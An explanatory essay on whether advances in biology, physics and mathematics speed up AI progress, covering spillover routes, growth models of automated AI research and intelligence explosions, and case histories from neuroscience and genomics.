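# Whether Progress in Other Sciences Speeds Up AI

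## The question, and five routes from other sciences into AI

Research on artificial intelligence has always drawn on other fields. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, got their name and earliest designs from studies of brain cells. Statisticians worked out much of the mathematics of learning from examples, and physicists and engineers developed the chips that carry out the calculations. When one field benefits from research that another carried out and paid for, economists call the benefit a *spillover*.

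Whether spillovers still affect the speed of AI progress is a separate question. It depends on whether AI capability would advance faster or slower if outside science did, and how soon. *Outside science* means research whose aim is not to build better AI, which includes most of biology, mathematics and physics. *Capability* means what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by the tasks it completes. *Trends in AI*, a running set of statistics from Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry, shows that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the group's capability index since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step appeared. A complete answer would give the number of those 14 points that depend on outside science, but the evidence is nowhere near precise enough for that.

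Forecasters care about this question because the answer bears on how far AI progress depends on the rest of the world. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and years of advances happen in months or less. It concentrates on a version that needs only better methods, code and data, not better chips. If that version is possible, a *frontier laboratory* (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) could pull far ahead while biology and physics continued at their usual pace. But slower fields would hold AI back if its progress depends on new chips, laboratory measurements or ideas from other sciences.

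The same dependence matters to anyone who wants to slow AI research while other science continues. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments restrict research on AI algorithms, and they hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". But *Article VIII* of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also restricts advances in making AI chips, and much of that work is physics and chemistry.

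### What raises capability directly

Outside science can only act on AI through something that AI developers use. There are four such inputs: compute, algorithms, data and researchers.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the chips that supply it. Training is the stage at which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. According to Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over a similar period the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three quarters of that growth and better chips for about a quarter, though the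 estimate is rough because the periods do not match exactly.

Algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns and answers, and data are the examples it learns from. Forecasters usually measure the two together as *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, though the name leaves out data. A method that reaches last year's score with half the compute lets a laboratory save the other half or use it for a stronger model. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that a large part of what forecasters credit to algorithms is really better data.

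*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides one fall in the cost of training a language model among several inputs. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing time to train GPT-2. Seven years later nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the code to the particular machines, and 8 from better data. Byrnes did not measure these factors, which multiply to 600, but chose them to see whether such an explanation could account for the total. Even as a guess, the split is useful because it separates cheaper hardware, which a physicist could have contributed to, from better data, where a physicist could have contributed very little.

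Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency is rising. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Byrnes counts only changes to the core learning algorithm and estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That period begins after the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the network design that current language models use, and the estimate also leaves out step-by-step reasoning and other changes that add new abilities without making old ones more efficient. If Byrnes is right, few ideas from any source have raised efficiency in recent years, so other sciences cannot have supplied many.

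The last input is researchers, and it is changing quickly. With AI, a laboratory can now add research labour without waiting for universities to train more people. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI systems finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, is doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

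### Five routes

The oldest route is through ideas and methods that scientists develop for other purposes and AI researchers then adopt. Machine learning, for example, has borrowed from statistics and statistical physics. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, a 2026 study of citations, found that both fields continuously supply methods to machine learning and receive relatively little in return. Such citations show that AI researchers use statistics, but not that they need new research in it, since a paper can rely on a result that is fifty years old.

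Ideas also take time to spread. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to track scientific findings in the American economy and found that they took about three years on average to pass between universities and firms. Science|Business (2023), in *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited*, covered a European Research Council report that put the average gap between a paper and its first use in a patent application at just under four years, though some papers took ten or twelve. Both figures measure only the time to a citation, and a working product may come years later. AI researchers post their papers online at once and probably move faster, but these delays give no reason to expect an effect within months.

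Better chips are the second route. Work on light sources and materials, for instance, lets a manufacturer such as TSMC print finer circuits, so the same money buys more compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares the delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Bringing new chip technology into existing factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Building the largest data centres, which house the chips, takes about two more years by Epoch AI's estimate, although this work can overlap with the other steps.

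A third route supplies data, tasks and *verifiers*, which are programs or procedures that check an answer automatically. Mathematicians use the proof checker Lean to confirm their own proofs, and AI developers can use it to mark thousands of a model's attempts at a proof with no human reader. Chan and colleagues attribute much recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of training, in which models generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Biology may not allow such quick marking, because cell cultures and clinical trials take time and money and give noisy results. A better laboratory instrument could therefore matter more to AI than a better biological theory, if it produced results fast enough for a model to learn from them.

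The fourth route is people trained in other sciences. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist before turning to AI. A laboratory that hires a physicist pays for the physicist's work, but universities and public funders paid for the education, so only the education is a spillover.

The last and least direct route is money. A new medicine or a cheaper source of energy makes the economy richer, and some of the extra income pays for compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this loop in a formal growth model, where higher output finances further research. The effect is probably weak at present. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in AI data centres was about 0.8% of American output in the first quarter of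 2026. So far, this investment has grown because its share of output has risen. If the share held steady, an economy 1% larger would mean 1% more investment in AI infrastructure, which is very little compared with the growth in the industry's quarterly chip sales, which rise 2.5-fold a year when measured in computing power.

The share of output spent on AI cannot rise forever, and there are signs of strain. A Brookings paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projected that five American technology companies would spend over $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow (reported by EconoTimes in *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026). In the paper's central scenario, AI infrastructure spending averages 3.63% of output through 2032, compared with 2.24% for the railroads between 1870 and 1890. Once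 investors refuse to let the share rise further, AI spending will depend more on the size of the whole economy, and so on the science that enlarges it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI depends on other sciences can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The historical claim is that other sciences supplied ideas to AI in the past. Case histories can test it by tracing a method from the laboratory notebook or physics paper to the AI system that used it. Citation records can test it on a larger scale, but less reliably, because authors cite some work that they didn't use and absorb other work from textbooks without citing it. Even if the claim is entirely true, AI researchers might still be relying on mathematics that was finished before they were born, in which case closing every mathematics department tomorrow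 would not slow them for a long time.

The dependence claim is that outside science sets the pace of AI now. Testing it takes two steps. The first is to find out which components account for recent gains, and the cleanest tool for that is the *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. The second is to find out where the important components came from, using records of inventors and their employers. Data on hiring, new companies and joint papers also help, because they show whether people and knowledge still move between universities and the frontier laboratories, but they don't measure how much capability results from that movement.

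The acceleration claim is that a sudden advance in outside science would speed up AI. It can be true even where the dependence claim is false. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10^29 calculations to train, while a human learns with about 10^24, a hundred thousand times fewer. Both numbers are very uncertain. But if brain scientists discovered how people learn with so little computation, and the method worked on chips, AI could advance suddenly even if brain science had contributed nothing to it for decades. Conversely, AI depends heavily on the physics of chip-making today, but a breakthrough there might not reach a data centre for years.

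Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the acceleration claim, so the evidence comes mostly from growth models and expert judgement. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that suggest what a large increase in new ideas might do. In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, which would mean 900 times as much thinking about AI. They guessed that progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the compute and time needed to run experiments as an obstacle. Five people from the interviewers' own networks are weak evidence for any particular number, but the obstacle they describe applies to ideas from any field, since an idea from biology would have to be tested on the same limited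 supply of chips.

### Spillover and common cause

Suppose mathematics and AI both speed up in the same year. Mathematics may have helped AI. Or AI systems may have produced the new mathematics, and the theorems then had no effect on any later model. Or both may have sped up because of a *common cause*, such as more compute or a training method that makes models better at both proofs and programming. Only the first case is a spillover from mathematics into AI.

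The confusion arises especially easily in mathematics because developers use mathematical problems to test models. A higher score on such a test is by definition a gain in capability, even if mathematicians have discovered nothing. AI-made mathematics counts as a spillover into AI if developers then use it to build AI, for example as a faster way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. Showing this requires tracing the particular theorem, tool or data set into a later system and measuring what it added.

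A natural experiment would be more convincing than a matching pair of trends. For reasons unconnected with AI, a government might cut funding for one branch of physics, or a new instrument might suddenly speed up one branch of biology. Researchers could then look for a change in AI progress after a plausible delay, and compare it with progress in areas of AI that had no use for that branch. Economists have struggled to make such comparisons even for ordinary industries. Griliches (1992) reviewed their attempts in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*. He judged many of the studies flawed, but came away with the impression that spillovers are common and important. That is a reason to expect some effect on AI too, but its size is hard to infer from these studies, because probably few of the industries they covered had a main input that grew fivefold every year.

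## What growth models say about help from other research

Another way to think about the size of a spillover is to use a growth model, which specifies how fast each field advances and how much it draws on the others, and then work out what follows. Davidson and colleagues built a model that links AI software to chip research, research in general and the production of ordinary goods. They used it to study when growth becomes *explosive*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Their equations can also show how much AI would gain if biology or physics sped up independently, but this requires a nonzero value for a term they set to zero in their main version.

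### From one field to two

Start with AI software alone, and let S stand for its quality, measured for instance by how much useful work it gets out of a chip. In the standard equation, a fixed group of researchers improves software at a speed proportional to S^(1 − β). The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate:

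growth rate of S = constant × S^(−β)

If β is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate. With any β above zero, growth slows as S rises unless something else makes up for it. So far, companies have done that by adding researchers and computing power.

If AI systems did all the research, better software could have the same effect, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how this changes the equation. S now appears twice, once as the stock of ideas already found and once as a source of labour, and growth accelerates if the extra labour outweighs β. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, software can drive its own acceleration when β is below 1 but not when it is above 1.

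Now add a second field, chip hardware, with quality H. Each field has its own β, and each also benefits from the other:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−β₁) × H^(φ₁)

growth rate of H = constant × H^(−β₂) × S^(φ₂)

The *spillover exponent* φ (phi) measures the benefit. If chips become 1% better, software research goes φ₁ percent faster. Software growth speeds up over time when φ₁ times the growth of H is larger than β₁ times the growth of S, and hardware growth speeds up when φ₂ times the growth of S is larger than β₂ times the growth of H. Multiply these two inequalities together and the growth rates cancel, which leaves the condition for explosive growth:

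β₁ × β₂ < φ₁ × φ₂

With both betas at 1, spillovers of 2 in one direction and 0.6 in the other are enough to create a self-reinforcing loop between AI and another field, since their product is 1.2. Two spillovers of 0.9 are not enough, since their product is 0.81. If either spillover is zero, the product is zero, so a field that helps AI but gets nothing back can speed up AI progress but cannot form such a loop with it.

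### Four sectors and their weights

For the version that they fit to data, Davidson and colleagues use four sectors: research on AI software, research on chip hardware, general research (which takes in biology, physics, medicine and the rest), and the production of goods and services. Growth is explosive if

1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

where each name stands for the share of that sector's tasks that AI performs.

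Tracing a small gain around the loop shows where the weights come from. Effective compute is the number of machines multiplied by the quality of their chips and the quality of their software. A 1% rise in effective compute provides 1% more AI labour. In a sector where AI does a fifth of the tasks, this raises total effort by about 0.2%, and the weight converts that extra effort into new effective compute. If the four sectors together add more than 1% to effective compute, the next gain is larger than the last.

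The weight of 1 for software means that 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1% better. In steady growth, the weight equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both to be tripling every year, which gives a weight of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, so the weight could be above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates 1.07 for the efficiency of AI software, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The weight could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

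Chip research gets a weight of 5 because it has been so productive. The same figure appears in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which reports that each recent doubling of cumulative research effort on hardware has led to roughly five doublings of performance. But that effort includes all the inputs to chip research, including equipment and materials. If thinking is 60% of the total, Forethought estimates that doubling the thinking alone leads to roughly three doublings of performance. A weight of 3 would raise the threshold for hardware from 20% of tasks to 33%.

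General research helps AI financially, by raising economic output. Part of the extra output is invested in new machines, which raise output further. When labour earns 60% of income, this repeated reinvestment multiplies the first gain by 1/0.6, so a return of 0.32 on general research would produce the weight of 0.53. Production can grow without any research. Doubling both labour and machines doubles output, so over time the stock of machines grows as fast as labour, part of which AI supplies.

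| Sector | Weight | Share of tasks AI must do if it automates only this sector |
|---|---|---|
| AI software research | 1 | about 100% |
| Chip hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | even 100% is too little |
| Production | 1 | about 100% |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. Their model reaches a singularity (the point at which its quantities become infinite) within six years. The sum in this case is 1.33, which is 0.33 above the threshold of 1. Chip research contributes 0.25 of that excess, production 0.05 and general research less than 0.03.

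### The spillover that the model leaves out

The weight on general research would be larger if new knowledge could directly improve AI software. Davidson and colleagues set such spillovers to zero in their baseline, so a theory of how the brain learns helps AI only if it makes the economy richer. This zero is an unmeasured assumption that keeps the mathematics manageable, so the small weight of 0.53 is not evidence that other sciences are of little use to AI researchers.

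Putting the spillover back is simple. Let G be the stock of general knowledge, and let it help software with exponent φ while software gives nothing in return. In steady growth, the drag from harder ideas (β times software's growth rate) must exactly cancel the push from more research effort and from growing general knowledge. Software's growth rate is therefore higher than it would otherwise be by

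φ × growth rate of G ÷ β

If φ and β are both 1 and general knowledge grows by 1% a year, it adds one percentage point to software's annual growth rate. If general knowledge grew by 2% a year instead, it would add one more point. Software that triples every year grows at a continuous rate of about 110%, so the extra point would be less than a hundredth of its growth. Byrnes's estimate for the core learning algorithm is much lower, at about 30% a year (a continuous rate of about 26%), but the extra point would still be only about 4% of that growth.

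A φ of 1 is also a generous assumption, because it means that 1% more knowledge across all general research, including crop breeding and heart surgery, makes AI researchers 1% more productive. The same φ would have a larger effect on chips. If doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, a weight of 5 corresponds to a β of 0.2, and 1% growth in general knowledge adds five percentage points to growth in chip performance. Most of that gain would take over a decade to arrive, because growth adjusts slowly when β is small.

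Adding the direct spillover to the four-sector condition, with a φ of 1 into software and the return of 0.32 used above, raises the weight on general research from 0.53 to about 0.85. The threshold for all four sectors together falls only slightly, from 13.3% to 12.7%. General research could set off explosive growth without automation anywhere else only if AI did all of that research and φ were about 1.5.

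Suppose the stock of general knowledge doubled overnight, instead of over the seventy years it would take at 1% a year. With φ and β both at 1, software progress would immediately run twice as fast, but it would also use up the easy ideas sooner. If software normally triples every year, progress would be only about 20% faster than normal after one year and 6% faster after two. Software would end up twice as good as it would otherwise have been, a lead of about seven and a half months. This estimate leaves out the time researchers need to notice the new knowledge and turn it into working methods, which may be longer than the lead.

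All of these results scale with φ, and nobody has measured φ for general research and AI. It probably differs enormously between fields, since a result in optimisation theory is much more directly relevant to training a model than one in geology. Economic historians have found ways to detect spillovers. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) counts a publication as creating a spillover into another field if its title resembles those of later publications there but not earlier ones. Applied to AI papers, this method could show which fields moved first. Estimating φ would also require an estimate of how much the spillovers sped up AI.

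### Growth that pays for compute

Because direct spillovers are zero in the calibrated model, general research can speed up AI only by increasing the money spent on it. If general research raised annual productivity growth by one percentage point, output and the stock of machines would eventually grow about 1.7 percentage points faster a year. Spending on AI would too, if it stayed a constant share of the economy. By comparison, *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% in both 2024 and 2025.

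Cunningham and colleagues include the same loop, but note that "output" can mean either national income or the revenue of a single AI company. A company that earns more can buy more chips long before national statistics show any change. Even revenue has a limited effect at present, because AI laboratories pay for most of their spending with outside investment. Their budgets depend on what investors expect AI to earn, and a medical discovery that made the country 1% richer would hardly change those expectations.

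Investors also have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to how rich the economy is. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors would probably fund tenfold increases and check the returns after each, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Larger projects also take longer to build, which lengthens the wait between steps.

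### Other models of AI research

Davidson and colleagues are unusual in including general research at all. In *Once AI Research is Automated*, for example, Forethought considers three loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, and builds more chips with the help of robots. As in the four-sector condition, progress accelerates if the returns sum to more than 1. Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and about 90% for all three together. These rough judgements are not independent, because all three loops are weaker than they look if extra intelligence turns out to be of little use in research.

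Forethought defines chip technology as the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. University physics does not appear anywhere in this scheme. If academic physicists helped to improve chips and nobody counted their work as chip research, the estimated return of about 5 on the companies' own research is too high. The same error could affect software, but it would probably be much smaller, since a percentage point or so of growth from outside help is small compared with a growth rate of 110%.

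In their main calibration, Cunningham and colleagues model only the feedback loop between AI and its own algorithms. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported working about four times faster with a model that scored roughly 16 points above an early 2025 one, which comes to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even that an overestimate, though they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. They include no term for outside science and leave models with several research sectors to future work.

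Tadepalli separates two things that the other models combine. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI already performs, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because with efficiency gains alone the tasks left to humans limit progress, and with capability gains alone the same compute is spread over more tasks. In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of cases.

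An outside idea about efficient learning would be especially valuable in one sense, because it would help where progress is slowest. But whether an explosion occurs in Tadepalli's model depends on the exponents, which describe how strongly progress feeds back and how quickly ideas become harder to find. A single idea from brain science would advance AI without changing the exponents. It could make an explosion happen sooner, but it could not cause one that would otherwise never happen unless it also changed how research responds to effort, for example by opening up a large new supply of easy ideas.

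### Bottlenecks and delays

The four-sector condition assumes that a large enough gain in one kind of research task can make up for slow progress in another. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that research seldom works this way. If progress depends on the geometric average of two equally important inputs, each starting at 1, then raising one input without limit raises progress without limit. With the harmonic average, which gives more weight to the smaller number, progress can at most double.

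Jones prefers something close to the harmonic average. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the typical field was close to this average, although the inputs it compared were members of research teams rather than people and machines. Everyday experience also supports this choice. Computers can take a minute to invert matrices that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly accelerated one step of drug design but did little to speed up the whole process.

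The resulting limits are severe. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If they all became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, because (1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25. If AI could do only half of what those inputs do, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, no matter how well it does them. Taking over 13% of those tasks is enough for explosive growth under the four-sector condition, but Jones's formula allows progress to triple at most at that share.

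The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a breakthrough outside AI could speed up AI research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that new results from other sciences make up 5% of what AI research needs. If those results became infinitely abundant, AI research would go about 11% faster. The slowdown from scarcity has no such limit. If those results became a hundred times scarcer and nothing could replace them, AI research would lose more than half its speed. So bottlenecks can make AI more dependent on outside science while making a sudden advance there less useful. How far this applies depends on whether AI needs new results or can manage with old ones, which don't run out.

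Jones also describes a "double bottleneck" that weakens the money route. Faster progress in drug design raises output only as far as the rest of the economy keeps up, and slow industries pull down the average. AI could enormously speed up research in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but these fields are a small part of the economy. It would speed up drug development and particle physics much less because they need experiments.

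Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's estimates give this some support. Tadepalli assumes slightly weaker bottlenecks than Jones does and gets a return of 3.45 on the capability side, where anything above 1 is enough. If only the bottlenecks were changed to match Jones's, the return would be about 2.7. However, the interval around the 3.45 estimate runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so it is weak evidence for either side. The disagreement is about how quickly the set of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking.

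Another limit applies even after that list is empty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that standard growth models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Real experiments have steps that must wait for earlier steps, and a million AI researchers need ways to avoid repeating each other's work. An outside discovery that only added another idea to test would have to wait behind many others. Faster chips, which physicists and materials scientists could help develop, would do more because they would shorten each experiment.

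Ord shows that an AI feedback loop cannot reach a singularity if each trip around it takes a fixed time, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. The time per trip must shrink toward zero. The four-sector condition adds up the strength of the loops but leaves out how long each one takes. Software has the shortest loop, and general research probably has the longest, because it has to pass through the whole economy before it pays for any machines. Over a year or two, the software loop could therefore matter most, even though hardware has five times its weight.

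## Case histories from brain science and biology

Nobody has measured how strongly outside science influences AI research, but one can trace individual ideas from a laboratory into an AI system. Brain science is the obvious place to start because AI researchers took so many names from it, though they took less of its content. Engineers usually borrowed one structural idea and supplied the mathematics, training method and computing power themselves.

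### From the cat's visual cortex to image recognition

In the late 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel put electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and showed them projected patterns. Spots of light had little effect, but a cell fired rapidly when the edge of a glass slide happened to cast a faint moving line. They went on to describe *simple cells*, which fire when a bar or edge appears at a particular angle in a particular place, and *complex cells*, which respond to the same angle anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell collects signals from many simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

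Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned Hubel and Wiesel's proposal into a computer model in 1980. His *neocognitron* alternates layers that detect features with layers that respond if any detector in a small neighbourhood does, so it still recognises a digit that has shifted slightly sideways. He copied this alternation from Hubel and Wiesel and repeated it three times. He also made all the detectors for one feature use identical connection strengths, so that what the model learns in one part of the image applies everywhere, although real neurons have no known way of copying each other's connections.

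Sliding one small set of weights across a whole input is called a *convolution*, which gives convolutional networks their name. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained such a network to read handwritten zip codes. Fukushima's program had sorted patterns without being given the right answers, but LeCun's used backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and then adjusts it. Many of the network's 64,660 connections shared values, so it had to learn only 9,760 numbers. It misread 5% of the digits in a test set.

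Convolutional networks took over image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the best rival. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics cards, and research on cat vision had contributed to neither the photographs nor the cards. Hubel and Wiesel had published their first paper on cat vision 53 years earlier. Findings typically take three or four years to be cited in industry, but that figure is a poor guide to delays as long as this one.

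The structure that convolutional networks borrowed from biology has since become less important. In 2020 Google researchers tested the Vision Transformer, which has almost no built-in assumptions about images. It cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures but matched or beat them after training on 300 million. The biological idea had substituted for data, and it lost much of its value once data became plentiful.

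### From animal learning to dopamine

Psychologists supplied the starting point for *temporal-difference learning*, a method by which programs learn to predict rewards. In experiments that Leon Kamin published in the late 1960s, rats first learned that a noise came before a shock. When Kamin then added a light to the noise, the rats learned almost nothing about the light. The shock reliably followed it, but the rats already expected the shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as an equation in which learning is proportional to the difference between what the animal gets and what it predicted.

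Their equation treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot explain how an animal learns from a chain of signals. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto extended it to run from moment to moment, and Sutton published the general method in 1988. At each step the program computes

error = reward now + γ × next prediction − current prediction

where γ (gamma) is usually slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a backgammon program rates its chance of winning at 60%, and after the next roll it rates the chance at 50%. The drop of ten points tells it that the earlier rating was probably too high, and it can correct that rating at once without waiting for the game to end.

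Animal learning theory contributed the idea of learning from surprise. Engineers added the comparison between successive predictions, proofs that the predictions settle on the right values, and neural networks to store the predictions. They also linked the method to dynamic programming, a branch of mathematics that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for planning decisions in stages. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon program used one of these networks to play backgammon nearly as well as the best human players.

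Researchers then took the idea back to biology. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and if no juice came, their firing dipped when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that the error in Sutton's equation behaves the same way. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard made a similar comparison with a newer algorithm, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average. They found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are, as they had expected from the algorithm.

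Today's language models use the method less than this history might suggest. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who once worked at DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that it was "kind of crazy" that language models learn so well without predictions of future reward. As he described it, training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. This is a little too sweeping, because OpenAI trained its early chat models with a method that does estimate future reward, but newer methods often drop that part to save memory and computing time.

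### Other ways to the same ideas

Both histories show that ideas from biology contributed to AI, but they cannot show that AI would have stalled without them, because similar ideas also came from work on engineering problems. Arthur Samuel's draughts program was already learning from the difference between successive evaluations in 1959, and Samuel got the idea from the problem of playing draughts rather than from experiments on rats. In the late 1980s, Alexander Waibel and colleagues made a speech-recognition network reuse the same weights at every moment of a recording, because a consonant is the same consonant whether it comes early or late. Biology may have saved engineers a few years, but the historical record cannot settle how many.

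Histories like these also concentrate on successes. Engineers have spent decades on networks whose units fire in brief spikes, as neurons do, but none of the leading language models with published designs uses them. A fair estimate of how much brain science helps AI would also count that effort and what those engineers might have built instead.

### Hyena and Evo: from language to DNA and back

Genomics is a weaker example of biology shaping current AI than it appears. DNA sequences are extremely long, and some of the models that process them have unusual designs that also appear in language models, but the language work came first.

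Transformers use *attention*, which compares every piece of the input with every other piece, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation. Hazy Research (2023), a laboratory at Stanford University, described its two-year effort to avoid this. An early design called S4 was based on state-space models, equations that engineers have long used to describe signals and control systems. S4 handled long inputs well but performed poorly on language. At worst, the gap between it and transformers was as large as the gap between a model with 125 million parameters and one with 6.7 billion. The researchers used small artificial languages to identify the abilities S4 lacked, then closed most of the gap with a second design, which still needed two layers of attention.

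Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, removed attention. Their Hyena design uses convolutions, as Fukushima and LeCun did, but each filter is as long as the whole input. Between convolutions, the program multiplies the signal by numbers it computes from the input, so the content of a text affects what passes through. The fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut from signal processing, reduces the computation for an input of length L from L² to about L log L. Hyena matched a transformer on language with 20% less computation at 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran 100 times faster than attention at 64,000. Poli and colleagues wanted models to handle longer inputs, such as textbooks, long pieces of music and very large images.

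Four months later, Nguyen, Poli and colleagues (2023) introduced a DNA model in *HyenaDNA*. They explained that such a model must handle long sequences without losing single-letter detail. Stretches of DNA more than 100,000 letters apart can affect each other, and a change to a single letter can completely alter what a protein does, so a model loses information if it groups letters into longer units. Earlier transformer models of DNA took in at most about 4,000 tokens at a time. HyenaDNA took in a million single letters, and at that length it trained 160 times faster than a transformer. Such long sequences made training unstable, so the researchers began with 64 letters and doubled the length in stages, a method that itself extended a practice from language modelling. With sequences of 450,000 letters, this cut training time by 40%.

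Hyena was then used for language again in StripedHyena, a language model that mixes Hyena layers with attention, which Together AI introduced in *Paving the way to efficient architectures*. The company lists HyenaDNA among four earlier projects whose lessons went into the design, but does not specify which lessons. Evo, a model of microbial DNA, then used the same mixture to read up to 131,072 letters at a time, according to the review *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. Researchers also applied Mamba, a rival design that also began with general sequences, to biology. They had to adapt it because it reads in one direction, while DNA carries information in both, according to another review, *Transformer models in genomics*.

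Biology's strongest influence was on Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues designed its architecture, StripedHyena 2, and chose the arrangement of layers by testing smaller versions on DNA (*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, 2025). They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Guessing at random among DNA's four letters would score 4. A version with only attention scored 3.09, one with long convolutions 2.87, and one that mixed short, medium and long convolutions 2.83. Measured in bits, the mixed version's improvement over random guessing was about a third larger than that of the attention-only version.

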